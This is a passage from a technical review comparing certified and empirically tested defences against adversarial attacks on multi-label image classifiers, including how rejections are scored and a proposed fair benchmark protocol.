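MultiGuard's VOC settings could not certify any image against the 0.004 attack. In the best case, the classifier predicts a true label for all 1,000 noisy copies, which gives that label's probability a lower bound of 0.990. To push the label out of the top three, an attacker needs three wrong labels to overtake it, and those three must share the probability it loses. The label therefore stays in the top three as long as its probability is above one quarter. With σ = 0.5, this holds up to a radius of about 1.50. Using 100,000 copies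 would raise the limit to about 2.20, still less than the 3.10 needed to cover the attack. With the original 1,000 copies, reaching 3.10 would require σ above 1, and noise of that size is as large as the whole range from black to white.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate into an ℓ2 certificate works just as badly. An ℓ∞ certificate for one grey level covers ℓ2 changes only up to a length of 0.004, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the entire change into one pixel value. A defender who expects both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks therefore needs a certificate for each.

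### Scoring rejected images

A defence that can refuse to answer has three possible outcomes on each image: a correct answer, a wrong answer or a rejection. Suppose a defence faces 100 attacked images with two true labels each. It finds both labels on 40 images, rejects 50 and misses both labels on the remaining ten. At least three scores are possible:

- Recall is 40% if a rejected image counts as returning no labels.
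- Recall is 80% if rejected images are left out.
- The success rate is 90% if every rejection counts as a success.

Melacci and colleagues used the last of these rules for attacked images. Their full defence scored 97.3% under APGD-T, but it would have scored at most about 18% if rejections had counted as failures.

The two rules suit different uses. A rejection is much better than a wrong answer if the system can hand the rejected image to a person, but it may be little better for a car that has to decide whether to brake.

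Certificates also differ in whether they count an alarm as a success. MultiGuard answers every image, so its certified recall treats any label it cannot guarantee as lost. DetectorGuard, the patch defence that runs a second network beside an object detector, counts an alarm as a success. Comparing their certified recalls would repeat the mistake of comparing 90% with 40% in the example.

A defence can also get a better single score just by using a stricter rejection threshold. Melacci and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/100,000 to 100,000 times the one they had chosen, and plotted accuracy under attack against the share of clean images rejected. With such a curve for each rejection method, readers can compare the methods fairly, at the same share of rejected clean images.

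### The gap on single-label benchmarks

Some papers now report both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same single-label model. One of them, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), explains why the two are hard to raise together. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the attacks that PGD finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks withstand attacks well but are usually hard to verify. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, typically computed with interval arithmetic, which makes the networks easier to verify but often lowers their accuracy on clean images.

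The best current methods combine the two. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) × distillation loss + α × interval loss

The distillation loss compares the network's output on attacked images with the output of an adversarially trained "teacher" network on the clean versions. Raising α shifts the emphasis of training from performance under attack towards provable robustness. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds than those from interval arithmetic gives worse results, apparently because they make the loss harder to minimise.

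On ImageNet, the models with the highest certified accuracy are very different from those with the highest accuracy under attack. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) presents BRONet, a Lipschitz-constrained classifier that needs no added noise. Its best version had 52.3% accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy of 40.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, 30.3% at 0.28 and 21.6% at 0.42. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares adversarially trained models under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of four grey levels. Their accuracy ranged from 26% to 64% under attack and from 50% to 84% on clean images. One of the strongest, a version of the Swin-L transformer, scored 62.1% under attack and 78.8% on clean images.

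The attacks on the Swin-L model could be about 14 times as long as BRONet's largest certified radius, assuming 224 by 224 pixels. Swin-L therefore appears far more robust than BRONet, but the comparison cannot prove it. No certificate supports the 62.1%, and an ℓ2 attacker with a budget of 0.42 could change a single pixel value by more than the four grey levels allowed to AutoAttack in this test.

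Saxena and Verma's study of traffic signs provides a closer comparison. PatchCleanser certified at most 4.8% of images without special mask training, while accuracy under actual patch attacks was 74.6%. If these figures describe similar classifiers, the true worst-case accuracy could be almost anywhere between them, a range of about 70 points.

An exact verifier would close the gap, but exact verification of neural networks is NP-hard. *Robustness Verification of Multi Label Neural Network Classifiers* (2024) presents an exact verifier, MuLLoC, which determines which labels are robust in the neighbourhood of an image. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of labels multiplied by the number of predicted labels. MuLLoC saves time by first trying quick queries that may settle whether a label is robust.

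### The case for certificates

Jia and colleagues' main argument for certificates is that stronger attacks often break empirical defences. The failures of RobustDet and SCEME support this argument, but "broken" defences vary widely in how much robustness they keep. The rule-based defence, which Jia and colleagues use as their example, still did much better than the plain classifier under the rule-aware attack, though partly by rejecting images. Adversarially trained object detectors lost some of their advantage in retests but still did much better than undefended ones. These results therefore give more reason to distrust detection methods than adversarial training.

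A certificate also removes the need to guess what future attackers will do within the threat model, although a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky noise sample. Each certificate applies to only one image. A certified recall of 66.4% is an average over 500 VOC photographs, and the classifier may be much less certain about images from a camera working at night. PatchDEMUX also cannot certify a new photograph whose true labels are unknown.

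Whether a certified budget is large enough to be useful depends on the threat. Many changes that nobody would see exceed an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so the objection that certified budgets are tiny is strong against MultiGuard. That objection is weak against PatchDEMUX, whose proof holds for any content in a patch covering 2% of the image, a realistic size for a printed sticker.

Attackers may also use an attack that the proof does not cover. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* points out that a model with a certificate in one norm may have none in another, and may do badly against patches or geometric changes such as rotation. It proposes training for several norms at once. Empirical defences have the same weakness. Ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training, for example, made one pedestrian detector more vulnerable to a patch. But a defender can test an existing model against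 a new threat in a day, whereas a new certificate may require a new theorem.

Finally, certification lowers accuracy and takes computing time. PatchDEMUX and MultiGuard lower clean accuracy and need many runs of the network per image. Lipschitz networks such as BRONet need only one run, but BRONet certified 21.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.42, compared with the 49% that Cohen and colleagues had certified at 0.5 with smoothing. Some newer methods are faster. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports competitive certificates at 9 to 12 times the speed of methods that clean noisy images with a diffusion model.

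Adversarial training adds no computation when the model is in use, but it too reduces clean accuracy. The undefended reference model in *VanillaBench* scored 93.6% on ImageNet, well above the best robust model. Part of that difference comes from architecture, so *VanillaBench* also compares each robust model with an undefended one of the same design.

### The case for attack tests

The main advantage of attack tests is that they can cover many kinds of threat. A tester can try a printed sign, an attack that hides one pedestrian while keeping every other label, or any perturbation budget in any norm. No published certificate covers most of these threats for a large multi-label classifier. For example, with a budget of one grey level, MultiGuard's VOC settings cannot certify any robustness, while the robust CLIP models kept about 37% mAP under the stronger of two attacks. A developer choosing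 a model for that threat therefore has to rely on attack results.

These results are informative only if the attack comes close to the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues' repeated PGD runs are some evidence that good attacks do, and some models barely lose accuracy when tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD. But one fine-tuned CLIP model's accuracy fell by more than 40% after the same switch, and nobody could have predicted that from the PGD result.

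This problem is probably worse for multi-label models because attacks on label sets are less mature than single-label attacks. Researchers have no equivalent of AutoAttack that they routinely run on label sets. A high score under attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a multi-label model than the same score would be for an ImageNet classifier.

A loose certificate can also mislead. A model with a certified recall of zero may be one that no attacker can fool, and a developer who selected models by certificate alone might reject it. This is a good reason to use both measures. The score under attack is still not a guarantee, however, and where a single missed label could kill someone, the developer may reasonably prefer a modest guarantee to a higher score that could fall sharply under a better attack.

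### The defences side by side

The table compares the defence families by the threats they address and the evidence for them. Its figures come from different tests, so they should be read across each row, not down the columns.

| Defence | Threat model tested | Guarantee | Cost on clean images | Cost per image in use | Strongest attack faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (CLIP) | ℓ∞, 1 to 4 grey levels | None | mAP from 52.0% to between 46% and 49% for three of the methods | One run | 100-step attack with full access; no AutoAttack on label sets |
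| Input cleaning (pixel deflection) | ℓ∞, chest X-rays | None | AUC from 0.88 to 0.70 | One run plus cleaning | Attack unaware of the defence |
| Shared-feature regularisation (ARM-SAE) | ℓ2, up to 0.5 on VOC | None for single images | Micro-F1 from 0.76 to 0.70 on Creepware | One run | Attack on as many labels as possible; no Auto-PGD |
| Rule-based rejection | ℓ2 of 0.5 on ANIMALS | None | Accuracy from 98.6% to 93.2% | One run | Rule-aware attack with full access |
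| WordNet check | ℓ∞ of 0.004 | None | Not reported | One run | Hierarchy-aware attack, never caught |
| Context check (SCEME) | Small changes and stickers | None | 10% of images flagged | Extra networks | Context-aware attack, caught 4% to 25% of the time |
| Agreement between tasks | ℓ∞, 16 grey levels | None | Depends on threshold | A second vision model | Adaptive attack on whole scenes, not single objects |
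| Lipschitz object detector (LipSSD) | ℓ2, up to 3 | None for detections | mAP from 78.7% to 56.6% on VOC | One run | Six attacks with full access, none on a single object |
| MultiGuard | ℓ2 of 0.5 | Number of true labels kept, with 99.9% confidence | Noise lowers accuracy; fixed number of labels | 1,000 runs | Every attack in the budget, by proof |
| PatchDEMUX | One patch, 2% of the image | Which labels are safe | Average precision from 91.1% to 85.3% | About 180 times as long | Every such patch, by proof |
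| ObjectSeeker | One patch, 1% of the image | Certified objects stay detected | Average precision from 94.3% to 92.9% on VOC | 121 runs | Every such patch that hides objects, by proof |

Only three of the defences have a proof of robustness, and all three require running the network many times. Of the others, adversarial training and LipSSD have been tested against strong attacks on the whole output, but none of the defences has been tested with a thorough search for the single label that is easiest to hide.

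### A fair test

Existing methods are enough to run a proper comparison. It would have seven parts:

1. **One starting point.** Every defence starts from the same network, such as the asymmetric-loss classifier at 448 by 448 pixels, and trains on the same VOC 2007 images. The test uses all 4,952 test images, or one shared random sample if that takes too long.
2. **One way of choosing labels.** Researchers set each threshold on clean validation images so that all models return the same average number of labels. They also report top-3 results, because MultiGuard always returns a fixed number.
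3. **Shared budgets.** Suitable choices are an ℓ2 length of 0.5, ℓ∞ changes of one and four grey levels, and a patch covering 2% of the image. Every defence faces all of them, including those it was not designed for.
4. **Attacks on each label.** The attacker tries to hide every true label and add every absent one, in separate attacks, both with and without holding the other labels fixed. A label counts as robust only if every attack on it fails.
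5. **Attacks on the label set.** The attacker also tries to hide all labels, replace the whole set and, with greedy search, flip as many labels as possible.
6. **Adaptation to each defence.** Against rule-based rejection, the attacker adds the rule penalty to Auto-PGD. Against smoothing, the attacker averages gradients over many noisy copies, and against masking, over many masks. Attacks transferred from other models help to reveal gradient masking.
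7. **Equal treatment of rejections.** Researchers set every rejection threshold to refuse the same share of clean images, for example 1% and then 5%. They report the shares of correct, wrong and rejected answers for clean and attacked images alike, and count a rejected image as zero recall in the main score.

Certified defences face the same attacks as the others, which gives each one an upper bound on its robustness alongside the certificate's lower bound. The attack has to target the complete defended system. MultiGuard's certificate, for instance, covers only the vote over noisy copies of an image, not a single prediction by the underlying network.

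Computing time is the main obstacle to a direct comparison. Attacking each of VOC's 20 labels separately on 500 images, with 100 steps per attack, takes a million gradient computations for an ordinary network. If every step against MultiGuard averages 100 noisy copies of the image, the same test takes 100 million. A smaller shared sample of images would make the estimates less precise but still allow a direct comparison, which the published results do not.
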